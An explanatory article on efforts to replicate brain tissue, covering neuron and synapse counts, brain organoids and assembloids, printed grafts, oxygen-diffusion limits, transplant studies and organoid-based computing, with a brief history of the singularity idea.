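# Synthetic replication of brain tissue: how close it is and what it would mean for the singularity

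## What it would mean to replicate brain tissue

Synthetic replication of brain tissue is the attempt to reproduce brain tissue or its functions outside the body. Biologists grow new neural tissue from living cells, engineers build electronic circuits that behave like neurons, and neuroscientists map an existing brain in the hope of simulating it in software. The subject belongs mostly to neuroscience and computer engineering, but it has long been associated with the singularity, the hypothesised point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to foresee or follow.

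### Neurons and what surrounds them

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branching dendrites collect input from other cells, and it usually has one long fibre, the axon, that carries output away. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and when input pushes that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. A neuron's spikes all look similar, so the information has to lie in which neurons fire and when. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts typical baseline rates in the human cortex and hippocampus at only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. Some animals barely use spikes. In the worm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to produce them, and others, such as most motor neurons, pass along smoothly varying voltages.

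A synapse is a contact through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical transmitter, which makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Synapses differ in strength, and their strength can change.

Plasticity is lasting change in synapses or neurons caused by activity, and it is the basis of learning. Synapses strengthen or weaken according to the recent firing of the cells they connect, and over longer periods the brain grows new contacts and prunes old ones. This makes a brain harder to copy, because a perfect record of every synapse at one moment would include what the animal had learned so far but not the rules by which it learns.

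Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how groups of neurons respond. They can alter how readily neurons fire or how easily synapses change, so the same connections can produce different behaviour at different times.

Glia are the brain's other main class of cell. They supply neurons with nutrients, wrap axons in insulation and clear used transmitter away from synapses. The human brain has an average of 84 billion non-neuronal cells, according to the review article *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of these cells are glia, and their total is about the same as the number of neurons. Nobody has settled whether a working copy must include glia. Zanichelli and colleagues list them among the features whose functional importance remains poorly understood.

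### How many neurons, how many synapses

Four species recur throughout the research, and their brains differ enormously in size.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 5,000 chemical synapses in the first map; about 6,200 in a more recent figure |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | about 140,000 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons; about 130 million detected in all |
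| Mouse | about 70 million | no whole-brain count; roughly 500 million to 1 billion per cubic millimetre of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion (plausible range 61–99 billion) | 100–1,000 trillion |

The fly figures are the most reliable of the large ones because Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, individually reconstructed 139,255 neurons from one female fly. Their software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, and the smaller number in the table counts only those between reconstructed neurons. Mouse neuron counts vary by breed. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in a common laboratory strain, compared with about 70 million in earlier work on Swiss mice. The best evidence on mouse synapses comes from small samples of cortex. One densely mapped cubic millimetre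 held 523 million automatically detected synapses, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses a density approaching a billion per cubic millimetre.

The commonly cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other whole-brain count he found used the same method on five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at their edges, and neither sex, age nor brain weight clearly explains the gap. The synapse count is a bigger problem for estimating what a copy would require, because it is uncertain by a factor of ten for the whole brain. The count for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet,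 is more precise, at about 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%.

Neuron counts are also a poor guide to ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The human cerebellum also holds most of the brain's neurons, about 69 billion of the 86 billion, and the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion.

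### Three routes

The first route is to grow the tissue. Stem cells in the right conditions turn into neurons and glia and arrange themselves into a brain organoid, a millimetre-scale ball of neural tissue. Fusing different kinds of organoid so that their neurons connect produces an assembloid. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a meeting in California in November 2025, covers both, along with transplanting such tissue into living nervous systems. The advantage of growing tissue is that the cells already have their natural chemistry, including the parts nobody understands. But the result is a general type of brain tissue, not a copy of a particular brain.

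Electronic replicas reproduce some of the behaviour of brain cells without using the cells themselves. They range from single circuits that imitate one neuron to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits communicate by spikes and keep memory beside computation, as brains do. The engineer has to decide which properties of a neuron are worth reproducing.

Mapping and running is the only one of the three that aims to replicate a particular, existing brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* splits it into two largely independent problems. Scanning establishes which neurons connect to which, through what synapses and how strongly. "Functionalization" establishes the rules for how neurons compute and how the results change over time. Both problems must be solved before an emulation can run.

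In news coverage, "synthetic brain tissue" often means living cells on a synthetic scaffold. One example is *Scientists engineer first fully synthetic brain tissue model* (Bernstein, 2025), a release published by the University of California, Riverside in November 2025. ScienceAlert described a scaffold about 2 millimetres wide, made mostly of the common polymer polyethylene glycol, on which donated neural stem cells attach and develop into neurons. "Fully synthetic" referred to the scaffold, which uses no animal-derived materials or added biological coatings, while the neurons were ordinary living cells. The scaffold is useful for drug testing because animal-derived materials make experiments harder to repeat.

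### Four tests of success

Replicating brain tissue can mean at least four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

One test is whether the copy's structure matches the original's, with the same kinds of cells joined by the same connections. A well-preserved dead brain passes this test, even though its neurons no longer fire. Another test is whether the activity matches, so that the copy's neurons fire as the original's would when given the same input. A model can do fairly well on this test with none of the original's wiring. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network by Immer and colleagues that learned to predict upcoming frames in a video of a larval zebrafish's brain activity using only the earlier frames.

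Another test is whether the copy can learn. A copy that reproduces an animal's responses but can't change with experience misses much of what the brain is for. The last test is whether the copy does the original's job in a body, taking in sensation and producing movement that has consequences. Here too, a system can succeed without passing the other tests. Vaxenburg and colleagues, in work that the same survey covers, built a simulated fly body that walked and flew along realistic paths, but a trained artificial network controlled it, not a copy of the fly's own circuits.

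How strict each test should be depends on what the copy is for. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat this as a trade-off between better performance and the resources needed to collect data and run the model. A drug company may need only realistic cells, but preserving a person would require passing all four tests, to a standard that nobody has yet specified.

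### Simulation and emulation

Researchers on the mapping route also distinguish simulation from emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the internal causes. They call it an *emulation* if it matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

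Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the writer's brain, so many different states fit the same text, and training on the text cannot identify the right one. The claim about the emulation follows from the definition of emulation and has not been tested, because no such emulation exists.

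Even people close to the project use the term "brain simulation" differently. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the survey, says that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, says they are not, because they process information through a different architecture, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping wings. Schons is right by the survey's definition, which only requires a simulation to match outputs.

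The phrase "at a chosen level" carries a good deal of weight. A program that reproduces the traffic of spikes between neurons, and ignores the molecules inside them, may be an emulation at the level of cells while being only a simulation at the level of chemistry. To stop the word from stretching too far, the survey sets a floor, which it calls a *minimal brain emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary by the same authors, gives the requirements in plain form. The model must:

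- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses);
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, meaning model neurons that ignore the cell's shape;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The full survey defines "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons, while the web summary defines it as 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume. A model that meets either minimum is not necessarily accurate, because accuracy is measured separately.

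The list includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation without being able to learn anything. The Asimov Press essay uses a stricter definition, under which any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and certain cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these.

### The simplest spiking neuron

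The point neuron that appears most often in large models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces a cell to one changing voltage and one equation:

`τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I`

V is the voltage across the membrane and t is time, so dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. V_rest is the voltage to which the cell returns without input, often around −70 millivolts. I is the input current, mostly from synapses, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance, so R I is how much a steady current would eventually raise the voltage. The time constant τ (tau), typically tens of milliseconds, sets how quickly the cell responds to input and how quickly the effect of that input fades. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second is the effect of the input current.

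The equation alone never produces a spike, so the modeller adds a rule. When V reaches a threshold, V_th, the program records a spike and sets V to a reset value, V_reset. Many versions then hold the neuron silent for a millisecond or two.

Suppose the cell resets to its resting voltage, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input with R I = 10 millivolts never triggers a spike, because the leak balances the input before the voltage reaches threshold. When R I is above 15 millivolts, the time between spikes is τ ln[R I / (R I − 15)]. An input of 20 millivolts gives a spike every 28 milliseconds, or about 36 a second. Increasing the input by half, to 30 millivolts, doubles the rate to about 72 a second.

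The model is popular because a computer can run this sum for billions of simulated cells. It has no dendrites and no ion channels (the membrane pores that real neurons use to produce spikes), and it does not learn unless the modeller adds a rule for changing the synapses. It also suits the worm poorly, because most of the worm's neurons do not seem to spike.

### The singularity and its neighbours

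The idea of a singularity got most of its present content from three writers, who meant somewhat different things by it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid growth in capability an intelligence explosion. He was describing a mechanism, and he did not call it a singularity.

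Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He borrowed Good's mechanism but emphasised prediction, arguing that once minds greater than human exist, the old models of the world stop working, and people living before that point can say little about what comes after it. He allowed that these minds might be enhanced humans rather than computers.

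In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" for a period when technological change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He placed it around 2045, based on long exponential trends across many technologies, and expected people to merge with their machines. He also described that future in detail, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that nobody can predict it.

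Human-level machine intelligence is a more modest milestone that forecasters ask about more often. It means machines that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people, although exact definitions vary between surveys. Reaching it would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much faster the machines could then make further progress.

Brain replication entered this discussion because the human brain is the only existing proof that a physical system can have general intelligence, and a good enough copy might reach human level without anyone first understanding how intelligence works. If the copy were software, its owners could also duplicate it and perhaps run it faster than a biological brain, which would supply the tireless machine researchers that Good's mechanism needs.

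## Growing brain tissue from living cells

Growing tissue is the only one of the three routes that already produces working human neurons by the million. Most of the organoids it produces are only a few millimetres across, and their cells are immature, resembling those of a fetus. Much recent research tries to overcome one or other of these limits.

### From a donated cell to an organoid

Biologists usually start with skin or blood cells from a donor. They reprogram these cells by switching on a few genes that are normally active in early embryos. Over several weeks, some of the cells become induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any type of cell in the body. These cells keep the donor's genome, so an organoid grown from the cells of a patient with an inherited disease has the same mutations. The organoid does not have the patient's memories, because genes do not record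 them.

The next step is neural induction. Unguided stem cells produce a mixture of tissues, so biologists block the chemical signals that would steer them towards skin, muscle or gut. Most of the cells then become neural progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons and glia. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University used a typical recipe in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*. They floated clumps of stem cells in non-stick dishes and added two blocking drugs for the first five days. They supplied growth factors that keep progenitors dividing from day 6 to day 24, then others that support young neurons from day 25 to day 42. After that they gave the organoids only a plain nutrient liquid, changed every four to six days.

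Progenitors arrange themselves around small cavities, divide there and produce neurons that move outwards, roughly as they do in an embryo. Many laboratories support the growing ball of cells with Matrigel, a gel extracted from mouse tumours, but the arrangement comes from the cells. This self-organisation lets biologists grow brain tissue without understanding how to design it, but it also means they can't specify the result in detail.

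Maturation takes months and seems to follow a clock inside the cells. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling* (Long and Han, 2026) reviews several very long cultures. Gordon and colleagues found that about 2% of the projection neurons (those with long axons) matched an early postnatal stage after 5 months, and about 15% did after 9 to 12 months. Faravelli and colleagues kept organoids for up to five years, and the cells' molecular age advanced at about the same rate as in a real human brain. When they moved progenitors from old organoids into new mixed ones, the progenitors skipped the early types of neuron and made late types straight away. Human cortical neurons take many years to mature fully, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broad Collaboration Produces High-Resolution Atlas of Developing Human Brain* (2026), so tissue that develops at the human pace would take as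 long, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to grow an adult brain.

### Joining regions together

A guided organoid usually represents one region of the brain. Assembloids add the connections between regions. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* describes one of the earliest assembloids, in which researchers fused two kinds of forebrain organoid and watched inhibitory neurons migrate from one into the other, as they do in a fetus. Later assembloids joined cortical and spinal tissue to human muscle, and the neurons formed a chain that ended on the muscle fibres.

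A Stanford group led by Sergiu Pașca has since rebuilt the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. The group grew four organoids, one each of the sensory neurons that serve the skin, spinal cord, thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and cortex (Goldman, 2025, *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*). Each was a little under 2.5 millimetres across and held close to a million cells. The group placed them in a row, where they connected and fused into a strand about a centimetre long with nearly 4 million cells. Goldman reports that this took about 100 days, while The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* reports 200.

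Waves of activity then began to travel from the sensory end of the strand to the cortical end. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn, triggered these waves immediately when the group applied it to the sensory organoid. The group also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mainly on pain-sensing neurons. Some mutations in it make people extremely sensitive to pain, and others leave them unable to feel it. When the sensory organoid carried a mutation that causes hypersensitivity, the waves became more frequent. When the group disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired, but the coordinated waves disappeared. Nobody had predicted this result. It is good evidence that the strand works as a circuit, because it would not have shown up in any of the four organoids alone. Pașca says that the strand does not feel pain, because it lacks the brain regions that make pain unpleasant.

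A Johns Hopkins University group aimed for breadth instead (Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems*). They grew cerebral tissue, midbrain and hindbrain tissue, and blood-vessel tissue separately, then fused the three in gel on day 20. Each organoid had 6 to 7 million neurons, according to Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid*. Between days 35 and 65, recordings on a microelectrode array (a chip surface of tiny electrodes) showed spikes and bursts becoming more frequent. But differences in bursts of network activity between the types of organoid were not statistically significant, so the recordings are weak evidence that joining the regions made the network work better.

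The group pooled gene-activity data from these organoids and from fetal brains, sorted the cells into clusters, and found organoid cells in 80% of the clusters. Popular Science described this result more broadly, crediting the organoids with 80% of the cells normally seen in early fetal brain development. The result shows a similar range of cell types but does not compare their proportions or wiring. The fetal samples came from about four to six weeks after conception, long before the cortex takes shape.

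In an embryo, neighbouring brain regions shape each other through gradual chemical signals, and the borders between them form in the process. *Organizers in a dish* points out that fusing ready-made regions into an assembloid loses some of this interaction. Assembloids can still show plasticity. Long and Han cover work by Patton and colleagues, who found that synapses in fused thalamic and cortical organoids strengthen and weaken in the standard ways seen in animals. That alone does not mean that the tissue has learned anything useful.

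### Printing and scaffolds

Printing gives biologists more control over where the cells go. A group at the University of Oxford turned human stem cells into separate progenitors for the deep and upper layers of the cortex, then printed them as droplets to form two-layered tissue. In an earlier paper, *Integration of 3D-printed cerebral cortical tissue*, the group implanted this tissue in slices of mouse brain kept alive in a dish. Neurons migrated across the boundary, and the calcium signals that accompany neural activity began to rise and fall together on both sides.

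Oxford Martin School's *Can 3D printing help repair the brain?* (April 2026) describes the next stage, tests in living animals. Human neurons in the two-layered grafts formed connections with specific targets in the brains of young mice, and recordings showed activity passing between graft and host. Adding astrocytes, a type of glial cell, improved the neurons' survival and maturation. In models of traumatic brain injury, the grafts with astrocytes were associated with smaller lesions. The results are encouraging, but the summary doesn't give the grafts' dimensions, cell numbers or ages, and an animal with a smaller lesion does not always recover lost abilities. The printed tissue also has only two layers, compared with six in natural cortex.

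Other groups print tissue by squeezing out a gel that contains cells. *Progressing Regenerative Medicine* describes tissue printed this way that contained cortical neurons and glia and formed excitatory and inhibitory synapses. The tissue also reproduced changes in synapse density associated with Alexander disease, a rare disorder of astrocytes.

A scaffold shapes the space in which the cells settle. One older design, described in *Engineered cell culture microenvironments for mechanobiology studies of brain neural cells*, is a doughnut of porous silk with collagen in the hole. Neurons extend their fibres into the collagen, so the fibres are separated from the cell bodies, roughly as white matter is separated from grey matter in a brain.

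The 2-millimetre scaffold from the University of California, Riverside, is made from a polymer that cells normally can't grip. To give cells a surface they could grip, Bernstein explains, the engineers pumped polymer, water and ethanol through nested glass capillaries into an outer stream of water, where the mixture began to separate. A flash of light then fixed it as a maze of rough-walled pores. *Bicontinuous Microarchitected Scaffolds Provide Topographic Cues That Govern Neuronal Behavior and Maturation* (Okoro, Dalsania and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural stem cells attached to this surface within 30 seconds. In longer cultures the cells spread, multiplied, turned into neurons and astrocytes, and showed increased synaptic activity. Encasing the scaffold in collagen, a natural protein, boosted three-dimensional growth, so the best growth may still depend on a biological ingredient.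 The material can support living neural networks, but the engineers did not design it to reproduce the brain's wiring. Its advantage over an organoid is that its pores let oxygen and nutrients reach cells in the interior.

### The limit set by oxygen

An organoid has no blood supply, so oxygen gets in only by diffusing from the surrounding liquid. Cells near the surface consume it on the way, so the centre runs out of oxygen if the organoid grows too large. A short calculation gives the size at which this happens.

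Take a sphere of radius R whose cells consume oxygen at a constant rate M per unit of volume. Let D be the diffusion constant of oxygen in the tissue, C the oxygen concentration at distance r from the centre, and C0 the concentration at the surface. Once conditions are steady, the oxygen that diffuses into any inner sphere of radius r must equal the oxygen that the cells inside it consume:

`4πr² × D × dC/dr = (4/3)πr³ × M`

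This simplifies to dC/dr = Mr/3D. Integrating from r out to the surface gives the concentration at every depth:

`C(r) = C0 − M(R² − r²) / 6D`

The lowest value is at the centre, where r = 0. It reaches zero when

`R = √(6 D C0 / M)`

Physiologists' standard values are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for D and, in liquid exposed to air, about 0.2 moles per cubic metre for C0. An adult human brain uses roughly 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, which makes M about 0.027 moles per cubic metre per second. With these values R is 0.3 millimetres, so a solid ball of adult-like brain tissue could be only about 0.6 millimetres across before its centre ran out of oxygen.

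A larger ball can survive as a living shell around a dead core. If the ball is big enough for its surface to be nearly flat, the same reasoning gives a shell √(2DC0/M) thick, or about 0.17 millimetres. This fits the usual estimate for three-dimensional cultures, which *Dynamic microenvironments for bone organoids* puts at 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. In brain organoids, healthy, neuron-rich tissue extends somewhat deeper, to about 0.25 millimetres, and oxygen becomes insufficient beyond about 0.6 millimetres, according to *Modeling Alzheimer's disease using human cell derived brain organoids and 3D models*.

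Lower oxygen consumption probably explains the difference. Immature neurons likely need less oxygen than adult ones, and *Allometric scaling in-vitro* (2016) cites several reports that cells use less in three-dimensional cultures than in flat ones. But because of the square root, cutting consumption to a quarter only doubles the radius, and replacing air with pure oxygen increases it by a factor of about 2.2. Extra sugar would not help much either, because oxygen is the tighter constraint in McMurtrey's diffusion models, reviewed in *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures*.

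Some published sizes are much larger. *Cerebral Organoids* reports that stirred bioreactors and related methods have produced electrically active organoids 5 to 6 millimetres across with almost no dead tissue. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because a solid ball of that size would need 70 to 100 times as much oxygen relative to its consumption. Stirring keeps the surface well supplied but does not improve diffusion inside. Fluid-filled cavities, sparse cells and slow metabolism could explain some of the discrepancy, and the same review reports that the neurons in mature organoids are only near the edge.

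Even a 6-millimetre organoid has a volume of about 0.11 millilitres. It would take more than 10,000 of them to match the volume of a 1.2-litre human brain, and packing them together would starve the ones in the middle. Goldman estimates that the Stanford strand has less than one 42,000th as many cells as a brain.

### Blood vessels

A real brain has capillaries within a few hundredths of a millimetre of almost every neuron, and large grown tissue would need something similar. One workaround is to keep the tissue thin. Qian and colleagues, whose work Long and Han describe, cut organoids into slices and kept them where liquid meets air, and the slices kept growing and formed distinct cortical layers. The method works well for studying tissue, but it can't produce thick tissue.

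To address this, the Johns Hopkins group included cells that form vessels. These cells influenced their neighbours even without carrying blood. Certain intermediate progenitors of the hindbrain appeared only in organoids that contained them, probably because of chemical signals that the vessel cells release. The group acknowledges that its organoids lack complete vascular networks. *Generation of Neural Organoids and Their Application in Disease Modeling* describes how bioengineers have also printed gel scaffolds that support cortical organoids and vascular cells together. Besides the right cells, a circulation needs connected, open tubes and something to pump fluid through them.

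*Applications of multiphoton microscopy in imaging cerebral and retinal organoids* describes how Mansour and colleagues placed human organoids in the brains of mice, injected dye into the animals' bloodstream, and saw it flow through the grafts. Long and Han also highlight experiments in which vascular organoids, held in a hydrogel, rebuilt tissue in cavities left by strokes.

### Human organoids in rats

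In the most detailed transplant study, Revah and colleagues injected human cortical organoids into the brains of rats three to seven days old, in an area that processes touch. The rats lacked the immune cells that would have rejected the graft, and their neural connections were still forming. Two months later, scans showed the graft in 81% of 72 animals. Grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months, and rat blood vessels spread through them. The group found no memory or movement problems in the rats.

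The human neurons received signals from the rats' senses. When the researchers moved a whisker, about 54% of the tagged human neurons fired more, although that was only 13 cells in three rats. The response peaked after about 650 milliseconds, which is slow for a response to touch.

The group then tested whether the graft could influence behaviour. They made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and ran an optical fibre into the graft. Thirsty rats got water if they licked during blue light but not during red. After 15 days, 8 of 9 rats had learned to lick more during the blue light, and none of the 9 control rats had. These grafts come closer than any other grown tissue to doing a job in a body. But the experiment shows only that a rat can learn to use a signal from the graft. The learning probably happened at least partly in the rat's own circuits, and the graft did not replace anything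 the rat was missing.

### What is still missing

The rat experiment also shows why organoids stay immature. At seven to eight months, overall gene activity in both the grafts and matching organoids kept in a dish was closest to the late fetal period, but the grafts were more mature. Grafted neurons had six times the total dendrite length and could fire faster. Since both groups came from the same batch of cells, conditions in the dish must have limited the others' development. Stress may be one reason. *Modeling Alzheimer's disease* describes organoid cells whose stress markers fell after transplantation into mice. Better conditions can therefore speed up some aspects of maturation, even if the cells' underlying pace of development is slow.

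Some cell types are also missing. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, originate outside neural tissue, so they usually have to come from another source. The Johns Hopkins group plans to add them, and in the Stanford experiment they came from the rat. The Stanford organoids that stayed in a dish had no oligodendrocytes, the glia that insulate axons. The grafts had oligodendrocytes but no inhibitory neurons. The grafted neurons fired together in half-second bursts with about two seconds of silence between them, and Revah and colleagues could not tell whether the missing cells caused this or it was normal for young cortex.

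Getting neurons to arrange themselves as they do in a brain is harder than growing a variety of them. The grafts contained the neuron types of several cortical layers, but the neurons were not arranged in layers. Sliced organoids do form layers, and Giandomenico, in work that Long and Han cite, grew organoids with nerve tracts that had a functional output. But the tracts in a human brain run many centimetres between specific places, and the Johns Hopkins group says its organoids lack long-range axons.

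Organoids grown from the same stem cells under the same conditions also differ in size, shape, structure and mix of cells, according to *Human Brain Organoids-on-Chip*. The Johns Hopkins group measured how consistently several marker proteins appeared across its cell lines and found an average reproducibility of 68%, ranging from 82% for one marker of inhibitory neurons to lower values for blood-vessel cells. An average organoid may be good enough for comparing patients with healthy people, but nobody could use this process to build a specified circuit.

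Finally, an organoid in a dish has no senses. Animals refine their brain circuits through experience, but an organoid gets none unless researchers supply it through electrodes, as some have done to make organoids play simple games. Nobody has given an organoid anything like the input an infant receives.

### Uses that do not need a whole brain

These gaps matter less to many biologists than they would to someone trying to replicate a brain. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* recommends first deciding which biological features a model must reproduce, and treating every model as partial. The Stanford model of the pain pathway revealed an unexpected effect of Nav1.7 with only four regions, and Pașca wants to use it to screen for drugs that calm the sensory neurons but, unlike opioids, don't affect the brain's reward system.

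An organoid in a dish can still be too simple to reveal a disease's defects. Revah and colleagues grew organoids from three patients with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder of development. The neurons branched abnormally in the grafts, but not in organoids at a similar stage in a dish.

Repair needs even less of the brain, because a graft only has to fill the damaged area and the patient's own circulation can supply it. The graft must still connect correctly, and an adult brain is less receptive than a newborn rat's. There is some evidence that grafts can form working connections in adult brains. *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology* describes human forebrain organoids that connected to the injured visual system of adult rats and responded to visual stimuli. In adult mice, grafted neurons in the visual cortex responded selectively to flashing lights and to gratings, according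 to *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*. These responses are still some way from restored sight.

The US government is now funding an attempt to repair the human neocortex with grafts. ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research, announced the Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT) programme in July 2025 (ARPA-H, 2025) and has since chosen a team led by Sophrosyne Biosciences (ARPA-H, *FRONT program selects performer team*). The team has five years, divided into three phases, to develop grafts of precursor tissue, made only from adult-derived cells, that grow into normally structured cortex after implantation. It therefore does not need to grow mature tissue in a dish. ARPA-H will measure how well the grafts integrate with healthy tissue, whether they form proper layers, and whether function returns. Jean Hebert, the programme's manager,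 says that no existing technology can do this.

A second programme, Brain Repair of Any Injured Neural Structure (BRAINS), followed on 2 June 2026 and extends the aim to any region of the nervous system. Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026) describes its goal as "non-human fetal tissue grafts". Because FRONT relies on adult-derived cells, the phrase probably means grafts that do not come from human fetuses. If either programme succeeds, surgeons could replace part of a person's cortex with new tissue, but the new tissue would have to learn whatever the old tissue had stored.

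## Living neurons used as computers

Electrodes can give neurons in a dish a crude substitute for senses and turn their activity into actions. Several companies and university laboratories now use living neurons this way as parts of computers. The cells clearly respond to the pulses they receive, but it is much harder to tell how much of the computing they do, because the ordinary software that prepares their input and interprets their output can do a lot of it.

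### The closed loop

Most experiments start with neurons growing on a microelectrode array. Software encodes information, such as the position of a ball in a video game, as electrical pulses, and the electrodes deliver them. The electrodes then record the neurons' spikes, which software decodes into an action, such as moving a paddle up. The action changes the game, the computer sends the cells feedback as further pulses, and the cycle repeats.

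The method predates its recent publicity. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace it to the early 2000s, when Shahaf and Marom demonstrated feedback-driven learning in cultured cortical networks. DeMarse and colleagues soon connected such networks to a task outside the dish.

Customers can now run experiments on living neurons over the internet. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, offers this on its CL1 unit, which keeps a flat culture of human neurons alive on 64 electrodes. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, offers similar access to organoids about half a millimetre across, each on eight electrodes.

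### When only the software learns

In reservoir computing, nobody tries to train the tissue. The tissue (the "reservoir") receives an input and responds in some complicated way, and the computer records the response as a list of numbers, x, such as the spike count at each electrode. A readout then calculates

`y = W x`

where W is a table of weights and y contains a score for each possible answer. The highest score wins. Training changes only W, using examples whose answers are known.

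A small example shows why the tissue might help. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. No weighted sum of x1 and x2 gives the right answer in all four cases. But if a neuron happens to fire only when both inputs are on, and x3 is its activity, then the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 2x3 is always right. A large network of neurons may contain many useful combinations like this, and the readout only needs the right weights to use them.

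But the tissue can't add information about the input beyond what the pulses carry. At best, it makes the information in the pulses easier for a simple readout to use. The natural control is therefore to train the same classifier directly on the pulses, without the tissue.

Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) ran this control at the University of Bristol in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*. They slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's output into eight regions and converted each region's activity into the number, strength, length and timing of pulses at one electrode. The pulses were delivered to FinalSpark's organoids, and the researchers used a standard classifier to try to identify the letter from the organoids' spike counts over the next half-second.

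Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The classifier averaged 61% with one organoid and reached 83% when it combined the responses of three. It scored 82% when given the stimulation pattern directly, without an organoid. Passing the signal through one organoid therefore made the letters harder to recognise, and using three only recovered the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids' real contribution is robustness. They corrupted half of the channels in several ways and compared the results:

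| Disturbance | Three organoids | Stimulation pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 55% |
| Uniform noise | 82% | 67% |
| Missing data | 72% | 59% |
| Outliers | 68% | 65% |

The differences are large in places, but they don't show that the tissue filters out noise. The organoids always received clean pulses, and the group corrupted the spike counts afterwards. The classifier also had three different organoid responses to each letter, but only one copy of the stimulation pattern. A fairer comparison would give it three separately corrupted copies of the pattern.

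The organoids received no feedback, so the study did not test learning. In *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, Ferreira (2026) quotes Liu as saying that the goal was to find out whether living networks could take part in processing a robot's sense of touch, never to prove that organoids could read Braille like humans.

Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, used reservoir computing on a much larger scale. They grew light-sensitive motor neurons from mouse stem cells and stimulated them with ten light patterns of one to ten flashes within 900 milliseconds. After an hour of training on 3,600 labelled examples, the readout could usually recover the number of flashes from activity at 128 electrodes. Accuracy averaged about 80% for the best of four types of culture and approached 95% in the best individual samples. A program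 connected to the light source could count the flashes perfectly, so the experiment measures how reliably the tissue preserves a signal, not whether it can solve a problem that is hard for computers.

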